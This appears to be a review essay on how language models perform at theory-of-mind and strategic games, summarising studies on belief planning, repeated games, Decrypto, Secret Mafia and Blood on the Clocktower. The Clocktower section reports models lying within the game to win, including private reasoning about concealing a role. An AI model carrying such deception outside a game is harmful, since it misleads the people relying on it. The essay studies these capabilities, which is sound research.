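| | Acting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
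| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 |
| People | 55 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 84 |

Two older and smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost never succeeded at acting. The other four were about equally good at answering questions, but GPT-5 was far better at acting than the other three. A spectator test would not have shown this difference and would have ranked GPT-5 last of the four.

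GPT-5 came out four months after o3, and its result is strong evidence that language models can plan changes to someone's beliefs. But it doesn't show that GPT-5 would have asked the MindGames bot the right questions. The characters in GPT-5's test go where the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. They have no private values, so the model has nothing to find out by talking to them. The task is closer to the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 also beat people.

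The comparison with people also has problems, because the participants were online recruits who had passed two practice tasks, and they dragged figures around a screen while the models worked with text. When every belief in the goal was true, the participants passed 89 percent of tasks and GPT-5 passed 87 percent. GPT-5's performance varied more than the participants' between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. Slater and colleagues say that the models may be using shortcuts. One obvious candidate is the rule that people believe whatever they last saw.

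### Newer models and when to ask

o3 is now several generations old, so its 6 percent tells us little about the best models of late 2026. Two studies of newer models look at parts of the same problem.

In *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 each talked to a wary partner, played by another language model, and had to work out how much of their information the partner already knew. Both got this right in about half of the conversations, even when instructed to think about the partner's beliefs. A common mistake was acting on a guess without first probing what the partner knew, although a clumsy question can also do harm when the partner is suspicious.

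Training can reduce this weakness. Xiao and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, whenever it correctly estimated what its partner had known at the start. The accuracy of its estimates rose from 36 to 53 percent, slightly above that of both larger models. The training also encouraged it to ask diagnostic questions.

Asking too much is also a mistake. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models ask about a missing preference only when it matters. Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and one of its preferences is unknown. The model should ask about that preference if the answer would change which apartment is best, and otherwise just choose the best one. In some other tasks, the group's objective is unclear. In others, no option meets all the requirements, and the model should propose changing one of them.

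GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 percent of 4,320 tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it already knew enough to act, and it failed to act in about one in seven of those tasks. It almost never missed a necessary question or change. Claude 5 Sonnet showed a similar pattern. o3 did roughly the opposite, but here the prompt listed asking as an option, like the menu that helped o1-preview, and the model didn't have to persuade anyone.

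Prompt wording mattered here as well. Some tasks came in pairs that looked alike, but the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 77 percent of these pairs. The figure rose to 98 percent when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain.

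## Repeated games against opponents with known rules

The characters in Slater and colleagues' tests believe what they see and don't try to predict what the model will do. In a repeated game, the opponent may be trying to predict the model's moves while the model tries to predict the opponent's.

### Habit, prediction and counter-prediction

Suppose two people play hide-and-seek with only two places, left and right, and choose at the same time each round. The seeker wins a point if she picks the same place as the hider and loses one if she doesn't. The scoring is reversed for the hider.

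Suppose a hider has gone left in seven of the last ten rounds out of habit. He is a level-0 player because he isn't thinking about the seeker. A level-1 seeker predicts that he will go left again, so she looks left. A level-2 hider expects her to look left, so he goes right. A level-3 seeker expects that and looks right. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. More steps aren't always better, because a player does best by reasoning exactly one step further than the opponent. A level-3 seeker who looks right loses to a level-0 hider who goes left out of habit.

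Researchers number the levels differently. ToM0, the simplest learning opponent in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek test, already tracks how often the model chooses each side, which is what a level-1 player does here. Their ToM1 and ToM2 programs reason about learners simpler than themselves.

Now suppose that the hider is a program. It stores a number for how likely the seeker is to look left, and after every round it moves that number 30 percent of the way towards what she did:

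new expectation = old expectation + 0.3 × (her move − old expectation)

Her move counts as 1 for left and 0 for right. If the expectation starts at 0.5 and she looks left twice, it rises to 0.65 and then to 0.755. If she then looks right, it drops to 0.53. A second formula turns the expectation into a probability of hiding on the right. Anyone with the formulas, the starting value and the record of moves can calculate the program's expectation in any round.

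More sophisticated programs store more than one number, and ToM2 stores 37. Two copies of such a program can make the same prediction about the next move and still react differently to that move, because their other numbers differ. The tester can look up those numbers, but a player who sees only the moves may be unable to work them out.

### Employees and inspectors

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared 2,099 language model runs with 251 people in two repeated games. They collected the model data between August and October 2025.

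In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The reported payoffs imply that the employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or for shirking when the employer doesn't, and nothing otherwise. Each model or person played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapts to the employee's choices. Some runs prompted the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own. GPT-5 got only the standard prompt because it already reasons before answering.

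| Average points per round | Standard prompt | Predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| People | 27.3 | – |

GPT-5 did about as well as people. An employee who tosses a coin in every round to decide whether to shirk earns 25 points on average, whatever the employer does. With the standard prompt, the other three models earned much less than that. DeepSeek shirked in almost 99 percent of rounds, which made it easy to catch.

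Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash for a prediction raised its payoff by more than half, although its predictions were right less often than chance. The payoff suggests that they were right about 45 percent of the time, since a model that acts on its prediction earns 50 points whenever the prediction is correct. That was still an improvement, because with the standard prompt it had made the right choice in only 28 percent of rounds.

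Having to predict probably just made Gemini's choices harder for the employer to exploit. Across the eight groups, those that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more. Sohail and colleagues say the prompt works by improving predictive reasoning. That may be true of GPT-4.1, whose predictions beat chance, but it doesn't explain the gains of Gemini and DeepSeek, whose predictions were no better than chance.

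### Fitting formulas to choices

To study how the players chose, Sohail and colleagues fitted cognitive models, which are formulas that turn the history of a game into a probability for the next choice. They compared four for the inspection game:

- A fixed rate, where the employee works with the same probability every round and learns nothing.
- Reinforcement learning, where the employee repeats whatever has paid off and ignores what the employer might be thinking.
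- Fictitious play, where the employee estimates how likely the employer is to inspect and responds to that.
- Influence play, where the employee also considers how her own choices change what the employer expects.

Influence play updates the employee's estimate like this:

new P = P + η × (A − P) + κ × (W − E)

P is her estimate of the probability that the employer won't inspect. A is 1 if the employer has just skipped an inspection and 0 otherwise, and W is 1 if she has just worked and 0 if she shirked. E is her estimate of how likely the employer thought she was to work. The numbers η and κ determine how strongly she reacts to each surprise.

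Suppose P is 0.5, E is 0.2, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1. If she shirks and the employer doesn't inspect, her new estimate is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.63. If κ were zero, the formula would be the same as fictitious play and would give 0.65. The estimate is slightly lower here because the employer, having seen her shirk, might inspect next time.

The researchers fit η and κ to each player's choices, then estimate how well each formula would predict choices it wasn't fitted to. Influence play scored best on this measure for people and for GPT-5. With the standard prompt, reinforcement learning scored best for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1, and nothing scored better than the fixed rate for Gemini. When the models had to predict first, influence play scored best for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and fictitious play scored best for DeepSeek.

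By this measure, Gemini became a second-order reasoner while predicting the employer worse than chance. A player can react to an opponent's expectations in the way the formula describes and still be wrong about what those expectations are, so the best-fitting formula is poor evidence of how well a player understands others.

A formula can also win the comparison without describing the player well. Sohail and colleagues checked for this by having each winning formula play the game. The formula that won for DeepSeek with the standard prompt chose to work in 66 percent of simulated rounds, while the real DeepSeek did so in 1.4 percent. Influence play reproduced people's payoffs, how often they worked and how often they switched well. For GPT-5, it roughly matched the payoff and the amount of work, but it switched in 43 percent of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53 percent.

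### Did GPT-5 adapt its depth of reasoning?

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reason at level 0, 1 or 2. Each program played 40 rounds, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. With each extra level, the average score per round fell by 0.03 points for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek, but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5.

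Sohail and colleagues then fitted a formula called CHASE, which tracks the probability of each level the opponent might be using and responds accordingly. According to CHASE, GPT-5 played one level above its opponent more often than at any other level, whichever opponent it faced. People clearly did this only against the level-0 program.

GPT-5 outperformed these participants, but it saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. It is less certain that GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning. Another formula fitted its choices better than CHASE after the penalty for complexity, although that formula also involves levels of reasoning and the two fitted equally well before the penalty. The analysis of levels left out the 45 percent of rounds in which CHASE didn't favour any level strongly enough. GPT-5 runs that adapted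 more often, according to CHASE, didn't reliably score higher.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) offers a simpler explanation for a similar success. The study used data from 411 people who had each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programs, and tested four language models against the same programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, largely because the models detected patterns in their opponents' play sooner.

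Wang and colleagues used an AI system called AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict each player's choices, rather than comparing a few handwritten formulas. They then studied the simplest programs that predicted almost as well as the best. All of these programs count the opponent's past moves and extrapolate the pattern, which is level-1 reasoning. They differ mainly in the size of the table they keep. The program for people counts only how often the opponent makes each move, so its table has three entries. The programs for the two Gemini models count how often each move follows each previous move, which takes nine entries, and the program for GPT-5.1 uses a table with 27.

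The models' advantage over people could come from deeper reasoning about the opponent or from better record-keeping. Sohail and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation, because none of their formulas includes a table like GPT-5.1's. However, GPT-5 saw only ten past rounds in their game, hardly enough to fill such a table. The two studies also used different opponents, so both explanations may be right. Wang and colleagues describe their programs as hypotheses about how the players choose.

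### From history to payoff

Xie and colleagues break successful play into steps and score them separately:

history → forecast of the opponent's move → best response → actual move → payoff

In live play, a model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds against each opponent and scores between −50 and 50 in each match. Choosing by coin toss averages zero. Live play measures whether the model can cope with an opponent that adapts to it. In tests with fixed histories, every model sees the same recorded rounds and its answers don't affect later rounds, so the models' forecasts can be compared. However, a model that forecasts well from someone else's match might do worse in situations that its own play creates.

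In live play, asking models for a prediction before they moved helped less consistently than in the inspection game. GPT-5.4 gained nine points per match as a hider against ToM2, but its gain as a seeker was too small to be clear. Against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, Qwen2.5-32B's score fell by about 27 points as a seeker and 32 as a hider when it was asked for predictions, though its runs with and without predictions may have differed in other ways.

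In the most informative test of GPT-5.4, Xie and colleagues used fixed game histories and had the model choose a move using either its own estimate of what the opponent expected it to do or the opponent's true expectation. Zhang and colleagues similarly supplied beliefs in their bargaining test. The results below are for 54 decisions from six matches.

| Belief that GPT-5.4 used | Chose the best move (%) | Squared error of its forecast |
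|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 67 | 0.043 |
| The opponent's true expectation | 96 | 0.015 |

True expectations yielded 0.19 points per round more than GPT-5.4's own estimates and 0.30 more than expectations taken from other matches. GPT-5.4's estimates seem to contain some useful information, since they did better than expectations from other matches. But in a larger test with 24 matches, its estimates had a squared error of 0.027, while always answering 50 percent, which is hard to beat in this game, had an error of 0.013.

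Choosing a move is easy once a player knows what the opponent expects. If the hider expects the seeker to look left, he will probably go right, so she should look right. GPT-5.4 can also do much harder calculations. When it was given the opponent's complete update rules and starting values, 52 of its 54 forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability. But it is weak at working out, from the moves alone, what the opponent expects.

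### Better play without better beliefs

Training can improve a model's play without making its beliefs accurate. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 9,600 decisions from recorded matches, each labelled with the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Its average score against ToM2 rose from −13.5 to 2.3 as a seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as a hider. A second version, which also learned to write down the opponent's strategy and next move, improved in both roles. But on fixed histories, this version's forecasts had a squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50 percent. Its reports of what the opponent expected were also worse than a constant answer.

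This can happen because the game only requires the model to pick the more likely side. Suppose there is a 55 percent chance that the hider will go left. A seeker who forecasts 95 percent picks the better side, but her squared error is (0.95 − 0.55)² = 0.16. Someone who always forecasts 50 percent has an error of only 0.0025, but that forecast doesn't favor either side. Qwen's training labels showed which side to choose and contained no probabilities, so it could learn to play better without learning to forecast accurately.

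Most of the improvement also came from no longer being exploited. The untrained seeker won only 36.5 percent of rounds (a score of −13.5), and after training it won 52 percent. Like Gemini in the inspection game, it mainly rose to the win rate it could get by tossing a coin, which requires no understanding of the opponent.

Training the model on the true probabilities worked better, but mainly when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. The model's squared error was 0.012 with this description and 0.052 with only the history. After further training in which half the examples left out the description, the history-only error was about a third lower than after the same amount of training on examples that all included it.

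### Knowing the level or working it out

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) report what looks like the same gap between using information and inferring it. They start from the problem that different levels of reasoning often lead to the same move. In rock-paper-scissors, if a level-0 player chooses rock, level 1 chooses paper, level 2 chooses scissors, and level 3 chooses rock again.

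They therefore designed games in which nearly every level up to 10 has its own move. In one game, two players each choose a number from 50 to 70. Each player earns that number of points, plus 24 if their number is exactly two below the other player's, or 8 if it is exactly one below. Level 0 chooses 70, level 1 chooses 68, level 2 chooses 66, and so on.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They either described the opponent's level to the model or let the model look at 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models. The last column gives the percentage of a level-1 opponent's moves that are the standard move for its level, calculated from the formula that generated the past moves.

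| Game | Knows the level (%) | Sees 30 moves (%) | Standard moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91 | 80.5–90.5 | 96 |
| Five-player ring | 41–87 | 55–66 | 84 |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5 | 10–18 | 67 |
| Nash demand game | 49–88 | 0.5–2.5 | 41 |

When the level was known, the models rarely miscalculated a step. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy because it tended to stop one level too early.

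Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy drops sharply in most games when models have to infer the level. But the last column suggests that much of this drop comes from the scoring. An answer counts as correct only if it is the best reply to the opponent's standard move, even though the past moves include random variation.

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of it and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent's standard demand is 19, so the correct answer is 18. But this opponent often demands 18, 17 or less. Against its actual mix of moves, a demand of 18 earns 5.9 points on average and a demand of 15 earns 10.5, so a model that responded sensibly to the moves it saw would get no credit.

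In the all-pay auction, the most profitable bid is usually one step away from the correct answer, and 78 to 90 percent of the models' answers were within one step. These results are therefore weak evidence that models can't infer an opponent's level. Xie and colleagues' comparison is more convincing because they score each choice against the probabilities the opponent actually used.

### What choices and probes can show

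Sohail and colleagues conclude that language models show clear signs of mentalizing, their term for inferring what others believe and intend. Xie and colleagues conclude that better play is evidence of adaptation but isn't enough to establish theory of mind. The two groups disagree about how much we can infer from good play and a well-fitting formula, but their results are compatible. They tested different models against different opponents, and Sohail and colleagues never asked GPT-5 what it thought its opponent expected.

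Fitting a formula requires only a record of choices, so it works for people and for models whose internals are secret. It can also provide evidence against some explanations. For example, GPT-5's choices in the inspection game were easier to predict with a formula that tracks the employer than with one based only on repeating previously successful choices. But a different process could have produced the same choices, and the comparison covers only the processes that researchers thought to include. The beliefs that CHASE assigns to GPT-5 are part of the formula, so they would be the same even if GPT-5 had arrived at the same moves by spotting patterns in the last ten rounds.

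Asking a model directly about its beliefs can reveal things that its choices don't show. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube put their sentence-by-sentence questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 in 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma. Against an opponent that chose at random, the model identified the type of opponent in only 26 percent of rounds but gave the best move an average probability of 87 percent. Defecting is the best reply to random choices, and it is also what this model tends to do when it is unsure, so someone who saw only its moves might have thought it understood the opponent.

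A wrong belief did more harm when the opponent copied the model's previous move. In about half of these rounds, the model finished its reasoning with the wrong opponent type, and in 95 percent of those cases it had earlier considered the right type most likely. The average probability it gave to the best move fell from 71 percent before reasoning to 35 percent afterwards. Some of these mistakes were unavoidable, because the last ten rounds sometimes fit more than one type.

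The probe also showed that the model's belief usually settled before its choice did, and that changes in belief predicted later changes in choice better than the reverse. We would expect this if the belief guided the choice, but it is only a correlation. The questions listed the five possible types, which the model might not have thought of by itself.

Changing a model's belief and seeing whether its choice changes is better evidence. Xie and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, giving it true expectations in some runs and expectations from different matches in other runs. GPT-5.4 clearly used the expectations it was given, but it may not form such beliefs when it plays without being asked for them.

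## Hidden roles, secret codes and group conversations

In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek test, a few numbers fully describe the opponent's beliefs. In word games and party games, the hidden state is what each player has seen and how they interpret it, and a player often has to track this for several people who have seen different things.

### A clue for only one listener

Decrypto is a board game in which two teammates exchange a code in front of an eavesdropper. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns it into a test for language models. The teammates, Alice and Bob, share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Eve, the interceptor, doesn't know the keywords. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and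 "takeoff". Bob and Eve guess the code separately, and then everyone sees both guesses and the answer.

Eve wins if Bob guesses wrong twice or she guesses right twice. Alice and Bob win if neither happens within eight turns. On the first turn, Eve can only pick one of the 24 possible codes at random. But once she has seen "lightning" and "Zeus" for digit 3, she will probably recognise another hint about storms. Alice therefore has to find hints that Bob will understand and Eve won't.

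Lupu and colleagues use a formula to show that Bob has to think about Eve too:

P(code | hints) ∝ L(code)^(λβ) × (1 − E(code))^(λε)

L is how well the code fits the meaning of the hints, and E is how likely Eve is to guess the code. β and ε measure how harmful a misunderstanding and an interception would be, respectively, and λ measures how carefully Alice chooses her hints.

Suppose the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" fits both star and jazz, so the codes 1-3-4 (with star) and 2-3-4 (with jazz) fit equally well. All the earlier hints for jazz were about music, so Eve would guess 2-3-4 with 60 percent probability and 1-3-4 with 10 percent. If λ, β and ε are all 1, the weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for star and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for jazz, so Bob should be 69 percent confident in star. To work this out, he has to consider what Alice believes about Eve, because Alice would probably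 have avoided a hint for jazz that she expected Eve to recognize.

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B, which played Eve. They then replayed the games with other players as Bob or Eve, keeping the hints people had written. The figures for models are averages of three runs.

| | Wrong guesses as Bob | Games won as Bob (%) | Interceptions as Eve |
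|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 40 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.7 | 17 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 18.7 | 7 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3 | 8.3 |
| GloVe | 20 | 0 | 9 |

GloVe is a simple program that matches words by how similarly people use them. It intercepted nearly as many codes as GPT-4o, so a moderate score as Eve requires little more than word association. As Bob, GloVe made the maximum of two wrong guesses in every game.

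Yet when GloVe played both Alice and Bob, the pair did better than any pair of language models that Lupu and colleagues tested. The two copies shared the same associations, so they could succeed without inferring what another player might think. Doing well with a copy of oneself is therefore weak evidence of inference. Hints from people are a better test, but they still put the models at a disadvantage, because the person playing Alice could see which earlier hints had worked for their human partner and tailor later ones to that partner.

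A small Llama model that other researchers had trained on stories about beliefs did worse than the ordinary version, intercepting 4 codes compared with 6.3.

### What Eve used to think

In a classic experiment, researchers show a child a Smarties box, reveal that it contains pencils, and ask what she thought was inside before she looked and what another child would think. Young children often answer "pencils" to both questions. Lupu and colleagues adapted this experiment by asking Eve, the interceptor, to guess the four keywords. They then revealed the keywords and asked, in separate prompts, what she had believed before and what a second interceptor would believe. They counted only turns on which her original guess was wrong.

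Most models did well when any answer other than the real keywords counted as correct, but none scored above 10 percent when the answer had to match Eve's original guess.

The lenient version is too easy, since four random words would pass. The strict version is too hard, especially in the question about the second interceptor. Someone else with the same evidence could reasonably guess "storm" where Eve guessed "weather", so a model may understand that the other player is mistaken and still fail.

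In another experiment, Alice had to predict Eve's guess after giving hints. All the models except Llama 3.1 70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would guess the code, but Eve did so only about 52 percent of the time. Lupu and colleagues think the models didn't take into account that Eve couldn't see the keywords.

That may be right, but Alice had to name a single code, and the true one was often the best prediction. If she had always named it, she would have been right 52 percent of the time. Llama's predictions were less accurate than the other models'. It would be better to ask how likely Eve was to guess the code.

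The models' explanations are stronger evidence of a mistake. Even on the first turn, when Eve had a 1 in 24 chance, they predicted that she would succeed, and only Llama's mentioned that she could only guess at random. And if Alice really believes that Eve will understand her hints, she should choose different ones.

These results are from 2025 and don't include any of the leading models of late 2026. In a summary of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Lupu and colleagues compare the models' mistakes to those of children under five.

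### Choosing the same word

A Schelling point is an option that people who can't communicate choose because they expect each other to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models choose different Schelling points depending on what the players know about each other.

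Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they choose the same word. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

| What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|
| Both know each other's profession | stitches |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but not the reverse | scalpel |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle |

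The prompts also tell each player what the other knows. In the middle case, the surgeon can get the right answer just by picking the word for a surgeon, so the tailor's choice is more informative. The tailor has to give up both "fabric" and "stitches" because the surgeon has no reason to choose either.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word almost every time in the first two cases. Most of the other models, which were smaller, did so in only 20 to 30 percent of games in the second case, usually because the player who knew more didn't account for how little the other knew. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to consider what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. The typical mistake was to choose the word for one's own profession.

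Two players who chose at random would both pick the expected word 6 percent of the time, but they could do better while still ignoring each other. If both always chose the word that comes first in the alphabet, they would win every game. They would also choose the expected word in three of the ten scenarios in the middle case and in six of ten when neither profession is known. Most models did no better than this strategy.

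The expected words are also somewhat uncertain. When neither player knows the other's profession, "bicycle" stands out as the odd word, but "stitches" also stands out as the only word related to two others. Nobody has yet tested which one people would choose.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so it may have scored high partly because it judged the words' associations the same way both when writing the scenarios and when answering them. The best evidence would be a model correctly changing its choice when only the players' knowledge changes. A general preference for certain words can't explain that switch, because the words and professions stay the same.

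Rocca and colleagues also found cases where a model's written reasoning correctly described what both players knew, but the players still chose different words.

### Surviving Secret Mafia

In social deduction games, players have secret roles and some of them lie about theirs. Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, report on the competition of that name. For NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, 76 teams submitted 944 agents to play four games:

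- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among three battlefields.
- A three-player prisoner's dilemma with discussion before each choice.
- Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue to help a teammate find the right words on a board.
- Secret Mafia, in which two of six players belong to the mafia and know each other. The others are two villagers, a doctor who can protect someone and a detective who can investigate someone. The mafia chooses a victim each night, and everybody votes to remove a suspect each day.

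Agents gained or lost rating points depending on how surprising each result was, given the players' ratings. A high rating in Secret Mafia mostly showed that an agent followed the rules when others didn't, though it could in principle show that the agent was good at working out who was lying.

The highest-ranked agent with fewer than nine billion parameters made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while an opponent made an error in 129 of them. In 61 games, an opponent's error ended the game. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 in a normal game, so agents had little time to infer anything.

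Codenames had a similar problem. An illegal clue ended 39 percent of its final-stage games. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, partly because the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation. Wang, Thöni and colleagues suggest treating a ranking as a measure of surviving other players' failures when more than about 30 percent of games contain an error and the typical failure comes before the halfway point.

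Memory also affects the results, so excluding the games with errors wouldn't be enough. In 45 of the Secret Mafia games, an agent tried to protect a player who was already out. One team added a system for remembering and analysing the discussion, and its agent's win rate fell from 25 to 17 percent. After the team trained the agent on examples from a stronger model, the win rate rose to 45 percent. A change of this size can come from using notes better, without any improvement in the ability to spot a liar.

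It also matters which side an agent is on, because the mafia know who is who and mainly have to hide it, while the villagers have to find out. One team raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16 to 60 percent, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88 and 96 percent. Villager results are therefore better evidence of inference, although a villager can still win because the mafia lies badly. Some mafia agents, for example, gave themselves away by including their private reasoning in public messages.

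### Conspiracies in Clocktower

*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, November 2026) reports results for newer models in Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Mafia. The evil players know their teammates, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players win if they vote to execute the Demon. Most players also have special powers, and some powers produce false information, so an honest player may be wrong.

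Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, ranked first, 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Elo ratings translate into expected win rates:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A gap of 430 points corresponds to 92 percent, so models clearly improved a lot at this game in seven months.

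In one game, GPT-6 Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who learns who might be evil. A teammate whose power worked even after death suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team executed him, and a good player then used a power to confirm that he had been evil. After that, the good players trusted the Demon more than anyone else, and evil won.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would secretly become the new Demon if the old one died. The model joined the calls to execute the old Demon and suggested which good player the town should execute next if the game continued. That player was the Saint, whose execution makes evil win at once. The model wrote in its private reasoning that the town "wouldn't have any way to know" about its new role.

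Both plots depend on predicting what other players will conclude from a piece of evidence, which is hard to explain by word association or good manners. But Patel picked these games because they were impressive, so they show that the models can make such predictions, but not how often they do.

The ranking also measures whole teams. Copies of the same model may work well together because they respond in similar ways, as the two copies of GloVe did in Decrypto. A test with mixed teams would show how well a model works with teammates that respond differently.

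Scoring the two sides separately helps distinguish skill at lying from skill at detecting lies. According to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish summary of the results, OpenAI's advantage comes from the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost equal on the evil side.

Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard, shows even more clearly how a single rating can hide differences between playing good and playing evil. Its top two models, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, have nearly identical ratings of 1747 and 1743. But Kimi wins 76 percent of its games as good and 74 percent as evil, while MiMo wins 88 percent as good and only 58 percent as evil. These rates are rough, since they come from 34 and 26 matches.

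A more direct measure would be to ask the good players during the game how likely each person is to be the Demon. Questioning a copy of the conversation, as Karpov and colleagues did, would leave the game itself unchanged. The answers would show whether a losing team failed to identify the Demon or failed to convince the others.

### Who should hear what

Ordinary conversations may have no winner, so researchers need another way to score them. SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, set a pattern for this. Two language models play characters with private goals, and another language model reads the conversation and rates how well each one did. Researchers can test almost any social situation this way, but a character can achieve its goal by being persistent or charming, or because the other gives in easily.

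*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) extended this approach to groups. Each of its 160 scenarios has three to five characters who can speak publicly or send private messages. In one, a manager plans layoffs with one colleague from human resources and one from finance. The manager needs to know the company's layoff policy, but the human resources colleague must not reveal that a particular employee is on protected leave.

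Four scores measure whether the characters share what they should, ask the right people for what they need, get the information quickly and keep secrets. The overall score is a geometric mean, so success on the other parts can't offset complete failure on one.

YS and colleagues tested six models, using a single model to play all the characters in each conversation. They also tried giving the models extra help. In one version, the model kept notes on what each of the other characters knew, wanted and thought. In another, a separate call to the same model gave advice about the other characters before each message. For GPT-4o, they added a control in which the model kept equally long notes about its own plans.

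| | Sharing | Asking | Speed | Privacy violations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no help | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, notes on itself | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o, notes on others | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, no help | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, advice about others | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

The last row shows the best overall result of any model. Asking was the weakest skill for every model, and in 80 percent of the failures the character never asked. This resembles o3's behaviour in Moore and colleagues' persuasion task, although here the characters had a list of who was likely to know what.

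The most useful part of the experiment is the control, in which GPT-4o kept notes about its own plans instead of the other characters. Most of the improvement came from keeping notes of any kind. Notes about others helped further, probably because they made GPT-4o think about the other characters, since both kinds of notes had the same length and structure. These notes helped with sharing, speed and privacy, but notes about its own plans made GPT-4o better at asking. Asking therefore seems to depend at least partly on planning, and a low score for it doesn't necessarily mean that a model has misunderstood who knows what.

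The sharing score also depends on how well a model follows instructions, since the prompt lists what each character may and may not reveal. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B lost points because they sometimes got the message format or the recipient's name wrong.

### Can a language model mark the answers?

YS and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to score the conversations. Two of the researchers checked its decisions on 30 conversations and judged 94.7 percent correct. They agreed with each other 95.8 percent of the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rescored 360 conversations, it ranked the combinations of model and method in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92).

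These figures are encouraging, but raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy. The characters asked for only 13 to 32 percent of the information they should have asked for, so a judge that always answered "didn't ask" would be right most of the time on that question. A chance-corrected measure, such as the kappa that Chan and colleagues used, would be more informative. It would also help if the conversations were scored by people who hadn't designed the test and couldn't see the judge's decisions.

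The judge also had a fairly easy task, which was to decide whether a character had revealed a particular fact, to whom and through which channel. GPT-4o did about as well at recognising facts and questions in Moore and colleagues' persuasion task. We can infer little from these results about how well a language model can judge whether someone was tactful or understood another person's feelings.

Rocca and colleagues gave their judge the harder task of deciding what kind of reasoning about the other player a text contained and whether it was consistent with the facts. They haven't yet formally compared the judge's answers with people's, so their explanations of why models failed are less certain than the failures, which a program can count.

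### Which scores isolate inference

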